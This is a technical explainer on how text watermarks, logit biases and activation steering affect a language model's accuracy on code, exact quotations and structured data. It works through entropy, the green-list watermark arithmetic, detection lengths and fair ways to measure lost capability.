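# How watermarks, logit biases and steering degrade code, quotations and structured output

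## How text is sampled, and why some tasks leave little room for change

A sampling-time intervention changes how a language model generates text without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers use several of these interventions for safety. Watermarks mark text as machine-made, logit biases favour or ban particular words, and activation steering shifts a model's behaviour by altering its internal state. They tend to do little harm in an essay or a chat, where many continuations would work. In a program, a quotation or a data file, there is often only one right continuation, so the same intervention can break the output.

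### From scores to a token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 entries or more. At each step it takes in all the text so far, the prompt and its own output alike, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

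$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 2 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 2 to just one logit multiplies that token's odds against the other two by e², or about 7.4.

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most likely token. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the toy probabilities sharpen to 0.98, 0.02 and almost nothing, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

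Deployers often also cut off the tail of the distribution, by sampling only from the k most likely tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some share p (top-p). They do this because each drawn token becomes part of the input for every later step. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a simplified model in which one rare token, once it enters the context, derails everything after it. They then tested real models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the uncertainty per step grew as the generated text got longer, which does not happen in human text. So a bad token can also harm the text that follows it, and there is no obvious reason why one introduced by a watermark would do less harm than one drawn by chance.

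### Shannon entropy

How much choice a model has at a given position depends on how spread out its probabilities are. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. Much machine-learning code uses the natural logarithm, which gives nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, and the entropy is 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has the remaining 0.01, the first contributes 0.99 × 0.0145, about 0.014 bits, and the second contributes 0.01 × 6.64, about 0.066 bits, for a total of 0.08 bits. Spreading the remaining 0.01 evenly over a hundred tokens raises the total to 0.15 bits, which is still very low. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty, which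 is easier to picture. That number is 4 for the four equally likely tokens and 1.06 for the 0.99 and 0.01 split.

Entropy measures the model's confidence, but a confident model can still be wrong. Entropy also depends on sampling settings such as temperature. The toy vocabulary above has an entropy of 0.13 bits at T = 0.5, 0.64 bits at T = 1 and 1.20 bits at T = 2.

### Three kinds of intervention

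A watermark hides a statistical pattern in text so that a detector can later tell that a machine wrote it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, were concerned about fake news, election manipulation, cheating on coursework and the leakage of synthetic text into future training data. *WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a newer motive, the European Union's AI Act, which requires AI-generated output to be identifiable. Watermarks act late in text generation. The green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues raises the logits of a secret, pseudorandom part of the vocabulary just before softmax. Other designs, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, leave the logits unchanged and alter how the program draws the token.

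A logit bias is a fixed amount that a deployer adds to or subtracts from the logits of chosen tokens. A small negative bias makes a word rarer, while a bias of −100 effectively bans it, since e to the power of −100 is close to zero. For safety, deployers can use biases to keep slurs or other harmful strings out of the output. A bias acts at the same point as a green-list watermark, but the deployer picks its tokens for their content, whereas the watermark's list is arbitrary and changes from step to step. Schema-constrained decoding is a stricter method in which a program identifies and blocks, at each step, all tokens that would break a required format.

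Activation steering acts earlier than watermarks and logit biases. It changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers computed layer by layer between the input and the logits. Steering adds a vector to these activations during generation to change a general tendency, for example to make the model refuse dangerous requests more often or flatter its user less. The model then computes different logits from the changed activations. Steering belongs with the other two methods because it leaves the weights unchanged, and because its effect reaches the text through the same softmax and can cause errors at the same positions. Its effect is harder to predict than that of a logit bias, because someone who adds a steering vector generally doesn't know in advance which logits will change or by how much.

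### Code, quotation and structured data

A constrained task has few correct outputs. Code is the most studied example. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) points out that a programming language has only a few ways of expressing the same meaning. One wrong token can also break a program. Researchers run tests to check whether a program runs and gives the right results. Park and colleagues use MBPP+, a benchmark of 378 Python problems with around 100 test cases each, and a solution has to pass every test. A model's pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt. On this measure, a missing bracket and a subtly wrong loop boundary count equally as failures, and an odd variable name does not affect the score.

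An exact quotation has one correct form, the words of the source in their original order. If a model quotes a statute and writes "must" for "shall", it has misquoted the statute, even though the sentence may read better. No measure of fluency will catch the error, so the text has to be compared with the source. The same is true of a name, a date or a dosage that the model copies from a document. Copying also leaves very few word choices for a watermark to alter. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the watermarked texts their detector missed typically involved memorisation, with the model reproducing human-written text exactly or nearly so.

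Structured data is text that another program will read, such as JSON, a common format of named fields and values. A missing quotation mark can make a whole record unreadable, but a format check catches it. A wrong digit in an account number is harder to detect because the record still passes that check, and the error may spread far before anyone notices.

*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) uses "constrained" more loosely, to include translation and summarisation, where the meaning is fixed but the wording can vary. Those tasks leave much more room for change than quoting a statute or writing a JSON record, so results from them don't carry over directly.

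### Measured entropy by task

Park and colleagues measured the entropy at every step of generation and averaged it for three kinds of text: continuations of news articles, solutions to school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and Python functions for MBPP+. As expected, mathematics and code both had lower average entropy than news prose, by Shannon's measure and by a related one. These are averages from one experimental set-up.

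*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports low entropy for two models writing kernels, short programs for graphics processors, in six programming languages and code formats. For gpt-oss-120b, the mean entropy per token ranged from 0.058 in CUDA, Nvidia's language, to 0.099 in TVM IR, a compiler format. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it ranged from 0.101 to 0.160. Whether these figures are in bits or nats, they correspond to between 1.04 and 1.17 equally likely options per token, so the average position in this code is roughly as lopsided as the 0.99 example above. The highest average for gpt-oss-120b is about the same as the lowest for Qwen3-Coder-Next, so a deployer who wants to know how much room a task leaves has to measure it on the model in question. The model's version also matters, since Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant,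 lowers entropy.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B generated while reasoning through problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. If the unit is nats, as is usual in this kind of work, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693. The next token was therefore practically certain at half of the positions, and about as uncertain as a coin toss, or more so, at a fifth.

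Indirect evidence supports this. Cao and colleagues found that token frequencies fall more steeply from common to rare in competition programs (an exponent of 1.5) than in Wikipedia articles and stories (around 1), so rare tokens make up less of code. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimated the temperature at which a model would have been most likely to write existing texts, and got 0.9 for code and 1.1 for jokes. That difference is statistically significant but modest, and it comes from small and medium-sized models.

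### Forced positions in prose, free ones in code

A task is constrained if few complete outputs are correct, whereas low entropy describes a single step at which the model puts most of its probability on one or a few tokens. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

Prose often leaves little choice about the next word. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama" (an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues), and after "The Berlin Wall fell in November" only one year is correct. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) examined three open models on finance questions and coding tasks, and found that a single token held at least half of the probability in 90% of next-token distributions. Such a distribution can still have an entropy of about 6 bits, if the other half is spread evenly over a thousand tokens. But the result shows that lopsided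 distributions are normal for these models, and not only in programming.

Average entropy hides how unevenly uncertainty is spread across a text. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that in reasoning text, the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy, so a small number of very uncertain positions determine the mean. Two tasks with the same average could therefore have quite different shares of positions where pushing the model toward a wrong token does damage.

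Code contains free choices, most obviously of names. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used a simple statistical model to predict each token of a program from the few tokens before it. For one language model's Python, the unpredictability was 4.31 bits per token with the original names and about 0.75 with every name replaced by a placeholder. Some of that difference is an artefact of using so few preceding tokens. A programmer may call a variable `total` or `running_sum`, but the name is fixed after its first use, which may be too far back for the statistical model to take into account. Because the same name can be a free choice on one line and forced on the next, *EARL* (2025), a study of hardware-description code, computes entropy for each position rather than for each type of token. Comments and explanations add further freedom. In *CATMark*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues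 (2025) tested models on answers that combine code with a comment on every line, which is closer to what a coding assistant writes than a bare function is.

A task can also allow more than one correct output while leaving little choice at most tokens. If a German sentence has two good English translations of twenty tokens each, and the first word determines the rest, the choice between them carries 1 bit, or an average of 0.05 bits per token. A watermark that works token by token can use only one position. Le and colleagues argue that such watermarks waste the freedom that constrained tasks have, and their own method chooses among whole sentences instead. On German-to-English translation, it scored 77.1 out of 100 at telling marked text from human text, against 45.7 for the green-list watermark, with almost the same translation quality (87.1 against 87.4). Exact quotation has no such freedom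 because only one version is correct.

The closest thing to a direct test of whether forced positions are the fragile ones varied the temperature and used no watermark. Wang and colleagues reran the AIME problems with one temperature for positions above the 0.672 entropy threshold and another for the rest. Raising the temperature at the uncertain positions gave substantially better scores than raising it at the low-entropy ones, where the model could end up writing nonsense. But the uncertain positions are not safe to tamper with either, because reducing the temperature there hurt scores more than reducing it elsewhere. Many of the tokens at these positions are words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", which can change the direction of an argument. How many of them do so is disputed. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classified tokens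 by function and found that fewer than 10% of the high-entropy ones had to do with planning, while most reflected variation in phrasing. Both findings can be true, in which case an intervention at uncertain positions would mostly change the wording and occasionally the line of reasoning.

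## Estimating the damage a watermark will do

A deployer can calculate roughly how often a watermark will make a model choose the wrong token, and how much text a detector will need to recognise the watermark. The green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is a good example to use because a single number, delta, sets its strength, and because many later designs are variations on it.

### The green list and the hard rule

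The simplest version works like this at each step:

1. The program runs the model on the text so far and gets a probability for every token.
2. It computes a hash of the previous token, which is a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input.
3. It uses the hash to start a random number generator, and the generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list of equal size.
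4. It draws the next token from the green list only.

Step 4 is the hard rule. Anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists from the text without running the model. To prevent this, a deployer mixes a secret key into the hash and hashes several preceding tokens instead of one. If only one token were hashed, an attacker could work out the lists by counting which tokens tend to follow which.

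The detector counts the green tokens and runs a z-test:

$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here T is the number of tokens, |s|_G is how many of them are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. A writer who doesn't know the lists should use about γT green tokens, and z measures any excess over that number in standard deviations. With a threshold of 4, the test wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. Under the hard rule every token is green, so with γ = 0.5, 16 tokens are enough to reach the threshold, since (16 − 8)/2 = 4.

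Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples of text whose first few tokens largely determine the rest: "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`. A person and a model would finish either line in the same way. If the model writes the expected tokens, their colours depend only on the hash, so its line gets the same z as a person's and the watermark can't be detected. The watermark can be detected only if it changes a token, which misquotes the saying or breaks the loop. The hard rule forbids red tokens, so it leaves ten forced tokens unchanged only if all ten happen to be green, a chance of 1 in 1,024.

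The z-test is also less reliable on such text because it treats each unmarked token as an independent coin toss. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so an article about him could look watermarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated sequence once, which leaves fewer tokens to count in repetitive text. In *BiMarker*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) object to using a fixed expected green count, γT. They compared human and watermarked continuations of the same news prompts and found a correlation of 0.7 between the two green counts. That figure probably overstates the link, since they kept only the human texts with fewer than 120 green tokens out of 200 and correlated group averages. But the effect makes sense, because where the wording is forced, both continuations use the same tokens and the hash makes the same ones green. Their remedy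 swaps the roles of the two lists at randomly chosen positions, and the detector compares the swapped positions with the rest. This doesn't reduce the damage, because the push on each token is as strong as before.

### The soft rule

The soft rule bans nothing. It adds delta (δ) to the logit of every green token before softmax. If the green tokens together had probability P_G, the new probability of token k is

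$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{\delta} p_k}{e^{\delta} P_G + 1 - P_G} \;\text{ if green}, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{p_k}{e^{\delta} P_G + 1 - P_G} \;\text{ if red.}$$

At δ = 2, the factor e^δ is about 7.4.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected that adding δ to the logits of green tokens would leave forced tokens unchanged. A token with a probability close to 1 has a much larger logit than its rivals, and it remains the largest even when it is red and they are green. Where many tokens have similar logits, the same δ shifts the choice strongly toward green, and this is where the text gets marked. They also proved that the average surprise of the next token, as measured by the unmarked model, can rise by at most a factor of 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ, which is 4.19 when δ = 2 and half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5). This limit is loose, and average surprise is a poor measure of correctness because one wrong bracket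 hardly changes it.

How well the argument holds depends on how the program picks tokens. Under greedy decoding, a forced token is safe as long as its lead in logits exceeds δ. If it has one rival and a probability of 0.99, it leads by ln 99, or about 4.6, which a δ of 5 can overturn but a δ of 2 can't. With one rival and a δ of 2, the token is safe above a probability of about 0.88. Under random sampling, no lead makes the token safe, because even the most likely token isn't always drawn. Any probability that the watermark moves to the rivals raises the chance of a wrong token by the same amount.

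### A right token at 0.99

Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, δ is 2, half the vocabulary is green, and the remaining 0.01 splits evenly between green and red tokens. If the right token is red, its probability becomes

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.005 + 0.005 \times 7.389} \approx 0.959.$$

If the token is green, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.994. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.977. The green case raises the probability only slightly because it was already close to 1, whereas the red case quadruples the risk of a wrong token.

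If a watermark lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.990 to 0.977 at each of 50 positions, the chance of getting all 50 right falls from about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) to about 31% (0.977⁵⁰).

When the model's doubt at a position is small, the watermark multiplies the average risk of a wrong token by roughly

$$\frac{(1+e^{\delta})^2}{4e^{\delta}},$$

which is 2.4 at δ = 2. So the damage depends on how much doubt was there already. At positions where the right token has 0.999, fifty in a row survive 95% of the time unmarked and 89% of the time marked. Near-certainty of this kind is common: an entropy below 0.01, which Wang and colleagues found at half of their positions, means a top probability of at least 0.9987 if the unit is nats. For a rough forecast, a deployer can run the unmarked model on typical tasks, add up the doubt (1 minus the top probability) at the positions that must be right,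 and multiply by 1.4 to get the expected number of extra errors at δ = 2.

The estimate rests on assumptions that fail in different directions:

- **An even split of the remainder.** Gu, Du and Grundy (2026), in *SSG*, point out that when only a few tokens matter, a random split often puts them all in one list. For m leading tokens the chance is 2^(1−m), or one half for two tokens. If a single rival holds the whole 0.01, half of the positions feel no effect, and a quarter see the right token fall to 0.93. The average still comes to 0.977, and the 50-position figure to 32%.
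- **Independent positions.** The same pair of tokens gets the same colours every time, so a line of code that repeats a pair repeats its luck. If all 50 positions were one repeated pair, the chance of no deviation would be 44%, with most of the failures in the half of cases where the right token is red.
- **Every deviation an error.** Some wrong tokens do no harm, such as an extra space or a different word in a comment, so the estimate is too gloomy for most real code.
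- **No cut-off.** Top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove the risk here, because the right token exceeds 0.95 on its own even when red. At 0.97 the order of operations matters. If the program cuts off the tail first, only the right token is left. If it adds δ first, a red token at 0.97 falls to about 0.885, and the cut-off lets wrong tokens back in.

For comparison, Gu and colleagues found that a watermark with δ = 2 lowered pass@1 from 31.8% to 26.2% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. About 14 positions at 0.99 would produce the same loss.

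### How much text the detector needs

Detection depends on how often the watermark can steer the choice. For this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a different measure from Shannon's, the spike entropy of a distribution p:

$$S(p, m) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + m\,p_k}, \qquad m = \frac{(1-\gamma)(e^{\delta}-1)}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}$$

They write m as z, but this z is unrelated to the z-test. When δ = 2 and half the vocabulary is green, m is 0.762. Spike entropy then ranges from 0.568, when one token has all the probability, to nearly 1, when the probability is spread over very many tokens.

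Their Theorem 4.2 gives a minimum for the expected number of green tokens in T tokens with average spike entropy S:

$$E|s|_G \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma e^{\delta}}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}\, S\,T$$

With the same settings, the fraction is 0.881. At the lowest possible S, the minimum share is 0.881 × 0.568 = 0.5, the same as in unmarked text. The signal is the excess over one half, so the expected z is at least 2√T(0.881S − 0.5).

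The news continuations that Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated had an average S of 0.807. Multiplying this by 0.881 gives 0.711, and at that value an expected z of 4 takes about 90 tokens, or a short paragraph. At S = 0.60, the product is 0.528, and the same expected z takes about 4,900 tokens. Even at that length, only about half of the texts would pass the threshold, because 4 is their expected z. A text would have an average S of 0.60 if 94% of its positions were like the 0.99 example and the other 6% were completely open.

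These token counts tend to be too high because the theorem gives only a minimum number of green tokens. For 200 tokens at S = 0.807, that minimum is 142.2, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted 159.5 on average. The gap is wider for sharply peaked text. If every position were at 0.99, the theorem would give an estimate of up to 113,000 tokens, while calculating the green probability directly, with the same even split, gives about 13,000.

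In their experiment, the detector caught 98.4% of the news texts at δ = 2, including all 375 texts in the top three quarters by spike entropy. The misses they print include a hockey report full of time stamps (S = 0.62, z = 2.40) and a football story that repeated its source almost word for word (S = 0.58, z = −1.13). Average spike entropy is only a rough guide to a single text, since a passage about the Bee Gees with S = 0.68 had a z of 12.73.

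### Raising delta

The obvious way to strengthen a weak signal is to increase δ. The table shows the calculation above for a text in which every position is at 0.99.

| δ | Average probability of the right token | Chance of 50 positions with no deviation | Tokens for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 61% | no mark |
| 0.5 | 0.989 | 59% | 600,000 |
| 1 | 0.987 | 53% | 118,000 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 31% | 13,000 |
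| 3 | 0.949 | 7% | 1,900 |
| 5 | 0.782 | about 1 in 200,000 | 88 |

No row gives a program that both works and is detectable. At a forced position, the green count rises only when the correct token is red and the model writes something else, so the signal consists of errors. At δ = 2, the 13,000 tokens needed for detection would contain about 300 errors, of which 130 would have occurred without the watermark.

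The trade-off between detection and damage is much better in ordinary prose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 76.7% of watermarked news texts at δ = 1, 98.4% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5, so raising δ above 2 adds little. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the best as a whole, raised detection at δ = 1 to 87.3% with eight candidates. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) tested 100-token answers to everyday requests, with a quarter of the vocabulary green. Accuracy at telling watermarked answers from human ones was 58.0% at δ = 0.5, barely above guessing, 80.6% at δ = 2 and 90.2% at δ = 3. They note that the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" leaves a model less choice of wording than a request for a haiku. Across the watermarks they tested, accuracy was about 10 points lower on the fifth of prompts with the lowest entropy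 than on the fifth with the highest.

The dilemma is worst for code. Gu and colleagues measured a fall in pass@1, yet the detection rate was only 22% at a 1% false-positive rate. They tried to get more signal from the same δ by sorting the tokens by logit, pairing neighbours and putting one of each pair in each list, so that the two leading tokens always have opposite colours. That raised detection to 39%. By the arithmetic above, it should also reduce accuracy. With a single rival at 0.01, the right token is now red and its rival green half of the time instead of a quarter, and the right token's average probability falls from 0.977 to 0.965. Gu and colleagues report no further loss, and their pass@1 scores rise for some models and benchmarks and fall for others. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

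A bigger model doesn't remove the conflict either. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), which studied watermarking existing text by having a model reword it, found that larger models kept better quality at a given signal strength, but only small models could reach the highest strengths.

Bahri and Wieting improved detection without raising δ by training a classifier to recognise the model's own style and combining its score with the watermark's. At δ = 0.5 the classifier alone was right 85.9% of the time and the combination 96.2%, close to the 98.2% that the combination reached at δ = 3. According to the table, a δ of 0.5 does almost no damage at forced positions, so a deployer who raises δ before trying this is probably doing more damage than necessary, at least for answers in prose. The figures come from an even mix of human and machine answers, and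 a school that must avoid false accusations would need a stricter threshold. No classifier can help with the fox sentence, because the text is the same whoever writes it.

### What post-training does to entropy

Almost every deployed model is a "base" model that has gone through post-training, which includes instruction tuning. Bahri and Wieting name post-training as a reason watermarks have so little entropy to work with. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured its effect on Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. They converted average entropy per token into an effective number of next tokens, sampling at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9. Post-training cut that number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and by as much as 10 at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. It had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the detail in the prompt.

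Most of the narrowing seems to come from fine-tuning on example answers. In one series of models writing stories, fine-tuning reduced the effective number from 4.05 to 2.35, and further training on human preferences reduced it only to about 2.17. But in the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, preference training caused more narrowing than fine-tuning did (25.6% against 14.9%).

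Constrained tasks offered less choice of tokens even before post-training. On multiple-choice science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, Yang and colleagues found 1.31 effective tokens for the 70-billion-parameter base model and 1.28 for its assistant version. The low temperature reduces both figures, which may partly explain why the gap is so small. Still, post-training seems to reduce choice mainly in the prose around the code, which would otherwise have carried the watermark's signal.

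Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check, can narrow the distribution further. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes a feedback loop in which rewarding successful tokens concentrates probability on them, so the model explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even smaller set. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) saw entropy collapse in this way when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The training limits how far each update may raise a token's probability, and loosening that limit from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy. In another run they held entropy near its original level, and accuracy on competition problems still improved.

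When Wang and colleagues used the same looser limit on a 14-billion-parameter model, entropy rose most at the positions where it was already high and hardly changed where it was low. So reinforcement learning doesn't always remove the entropy a watermark needs, and two models trained with it may differ greatly in how much they have left.

A sharper model is also harder to damage. If post-training raises the probability of the right token from 0.99 to 0.999, then at δ = 2 the chance of choosing the right token at all 50 positions rises from 31% to 89%. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied ordinary sampling settings. Moving from cautious to unrestricted sampling, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 18.6% of its accuracy on the science questions, while the assistant version lost only 3.3%. The 8-billion-parameter pair lost 31.5% and 19.8%, so smaller assistants remain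 fragile. Sharpening weakens detection far more than it protects the output, because the text needed for an expected z of 4 grows from 13,000 tokens to about 1.2 million. A developer who tuned δ on a base model will therefore find the assistant's output less damaged than expected and the mark nearly gone, and will be tempted to raise δ.

All of these estimates assume that the model's most probable token is the right one, and reinforcement learning can weaken that assumption. Jin and colleagues found that it made their model more confident in both right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A token with a probability of 0.99 in such a model is less likely to be correct than one with the same probability in the model before reinforcement learning.

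## Measuring the loss of capability

A deployer can use token probabilities to estimate how likely a watermark is to change a token, but not whether the change will break anything. Finding that out requires running real tasks with and without the intervention and comparing the scores. Many published comparisons are of little help because they cover too few tasks or use a score that errors barely affect.

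### Running the comparison

The two runs should share the same model, prompts, temperature, top-p and token limit, so that the intervention is the only difference. Each task then has a pair of outcomes, and the loss is the number of answers that go from right to wrong minus the number that go from wrong to right, divided by the number of tasks. Random sampling alone produces changes in both directions, so an evaluator who counts only the newly broken answers will overstate the damage. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) applies this paired method to factual accuracy and also keeps the random seeds the same. Shared seeds probably help little after the first changed token, because the two texts then diverge.

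An intervention can also change the length of the output. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a watermark they developed at Meta. On 6,000 questions, their model reasoned for an average of 240 tokens with the watermark and 207 without it. They attributed the difference to chance, but reasoning was longer with the watermark in all five languages they tested. Under a token limit that cuts off long reasoning, such a difference would lower the model's score.

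Measurements of lost capability have to include broken output. In *DenMark*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) threw out texts that were shorter than 150 tokens or very repetitive before testing their detector. That is reasonable for measuring how well a detector works, but in a test of capability it would remove some of the worst failures.

### Matching the detection rate

A weak watermark nearly always looks less harmful than a strong one, so the losses from two methods can be compared fairly only when the methods are equally detectable. A detector gives each text a score and flags the texts above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of marked texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate should be reported with its false-positive rate, as in "90% at 1%". At a 1% false-positive rate,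 a detector wrongly flags about 100 of every 10,000 human essays.

Many papers also report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it includes false-positive rates nobody would accept. When Ma and colleagues rewrote marked texts to see which watermarks survived, the best existing method had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 44% of the texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

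Different watermarking methods need different deltas to be equally detectable. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) looked for settings that would detect 75% of watermarked 50-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate. On LLaMA-7B, the ordinary green-list watermark needed a delta of 2.13 with a tenth of the vocabulary green. SIR, a variant that derives its green list from the meaning of the preceding text, needed only 1.31 with about half the vocabulary green. A third method, EWD, marks text exactly as the green-list watermark does but gives uncertain positions more weight during detection. This better detector reached the target with a delta of 1.72, which allows the deployer to use a weaker watermark.

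*WaterBench* (2023) also tunes each method to a common strength before comparing them, and *WaterSearch* (2025) does so at a detection rate of 95%. Ajith and colleagues object that many combinations of delta and green share give the same detection rate, some with more damage than others, so a comparison that picks one arbitrarily may make a good method look bad. They picked the combination that raised perplexity least. The matching is also approximate, because they used 200 prompts, and a detection rate of 75% on 200 texts has a standard error of about 3 points.

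The choice of texts used for the matching also matters. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) tuned eight watermarking methods on one anchor dataset and then ran them on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. The methods performed inconsistently across those levels, and the trade-off between detection and output quality varied with the task and its entropy. Common changes that users make to text without intending to remove a watermark also weakened the signal substantially. These results are unsurprising, given that detection was much lower on code than on news at the same delta of 2. Methods with equal detection rates on prose may have quite different rates on code, so a deployer who needs to mark code should set the watermark's strength on code and expect a greater loss of quality.

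### Scores that fail when the task fails

For code, the usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts at each problem and see whether any of them works, but this gives a noisy result. The OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval in 2021 instead makes a larger number of attempts n, counts the c that pass, and computes

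$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

A high k can hide damage. If a watermark reduces the passing attempts from 8 in 10 to 6 in 10, pass@1 falls from 80% to 60% while pass@5 stays at 100%, because any five of the ten attempts still include one that passes. Most people who ask for code run the first answer they get, so pass@1 matters most. A larger k is useful for detecting a different fault. With some watermarks, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt under the same key, so a user who asks again gets the same bug, and pass@5 is no higher than pass@1.

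For quotations, exact match is the share of outputs identical to the source. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the source, and it helps distinguish a small copying error from an invented quotation. It can't replace exact match, though. Changing "shall" to "must" in a 200-character clause takes only 5 character edits, so the misquotation still scores 97.5% for similarity. Before comparing, the evaluator should decide which differences are harmless, such as curly versus straight quotation marks, and apply the same rule to both runs. *ArcMark* (2026) uses both exact match and edit similarity on Python code completion, where its watermark caused no drop clearly larger than the standard errors.

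Structured data needs one score for format and another for content. Schema validity is the share of records that parse and satisfy the required format, and field accuracy is the share of fields with the right value. An invalid record should count as having every field wrong, because otherwise an intervention that breaks the hardest records could appear to improve accuracy. If 90 of 100 records are valid and 99% of the fields in those are right, field accuracy is 89%, whereas scoring only the valid records would give 99%. If each record has ten fields and errors are independent, only about 81 of the 100 records are entirely right, which is probably the figure that matters to whoever processes them.

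Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. Ajith and colleagues subtract a random guesser's score from both the watermarked and the unwatermarked score, then divide the corrected watermarked score by the corrected unwatermarked one. A result of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the watermarked model does no better than guessing. On a test with four options, a fall from 60% to 50% is a loss of 29% by this measure, compared with 17% without the correction.

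### Perplexity

Much of the early work on watermarks measured quality by perplexity instead. An evaluator model reads the finished text and computes how surprising it finds each token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Lower values mean more predictable text. The measure is cheap, needs no answer key and works for any prompt.

Because perplexity is an average, a single error barely changes it. If a watermark replaces one token in a 200-token program, which had a probability of 0.99, with a token at 0.001, perplexity rises by about 3.5%, and the program may no longer run. Harmless rewording changes perplexity far more. In *Look It Up* (2026), a logit-biasing watermark raised median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58. The paper includes perplexity "only because it is customary" and relies on other measures.

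Perplexity can also improve as the text gets worse, because a model stuck in a loop is very predictable. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), which tried to use activation steering as a watermark, found a setting that raised perplexity by only 15% while the model wrote "singular and singularly singular" over and over. With weaker steering, perplexity fell to 0.72 of its original value, which would suggest that steering had improved the text. *WeaveMark* (2026) reports the same problem with repetition in a compressed 8-billion-parameter model, with and without watermarks.

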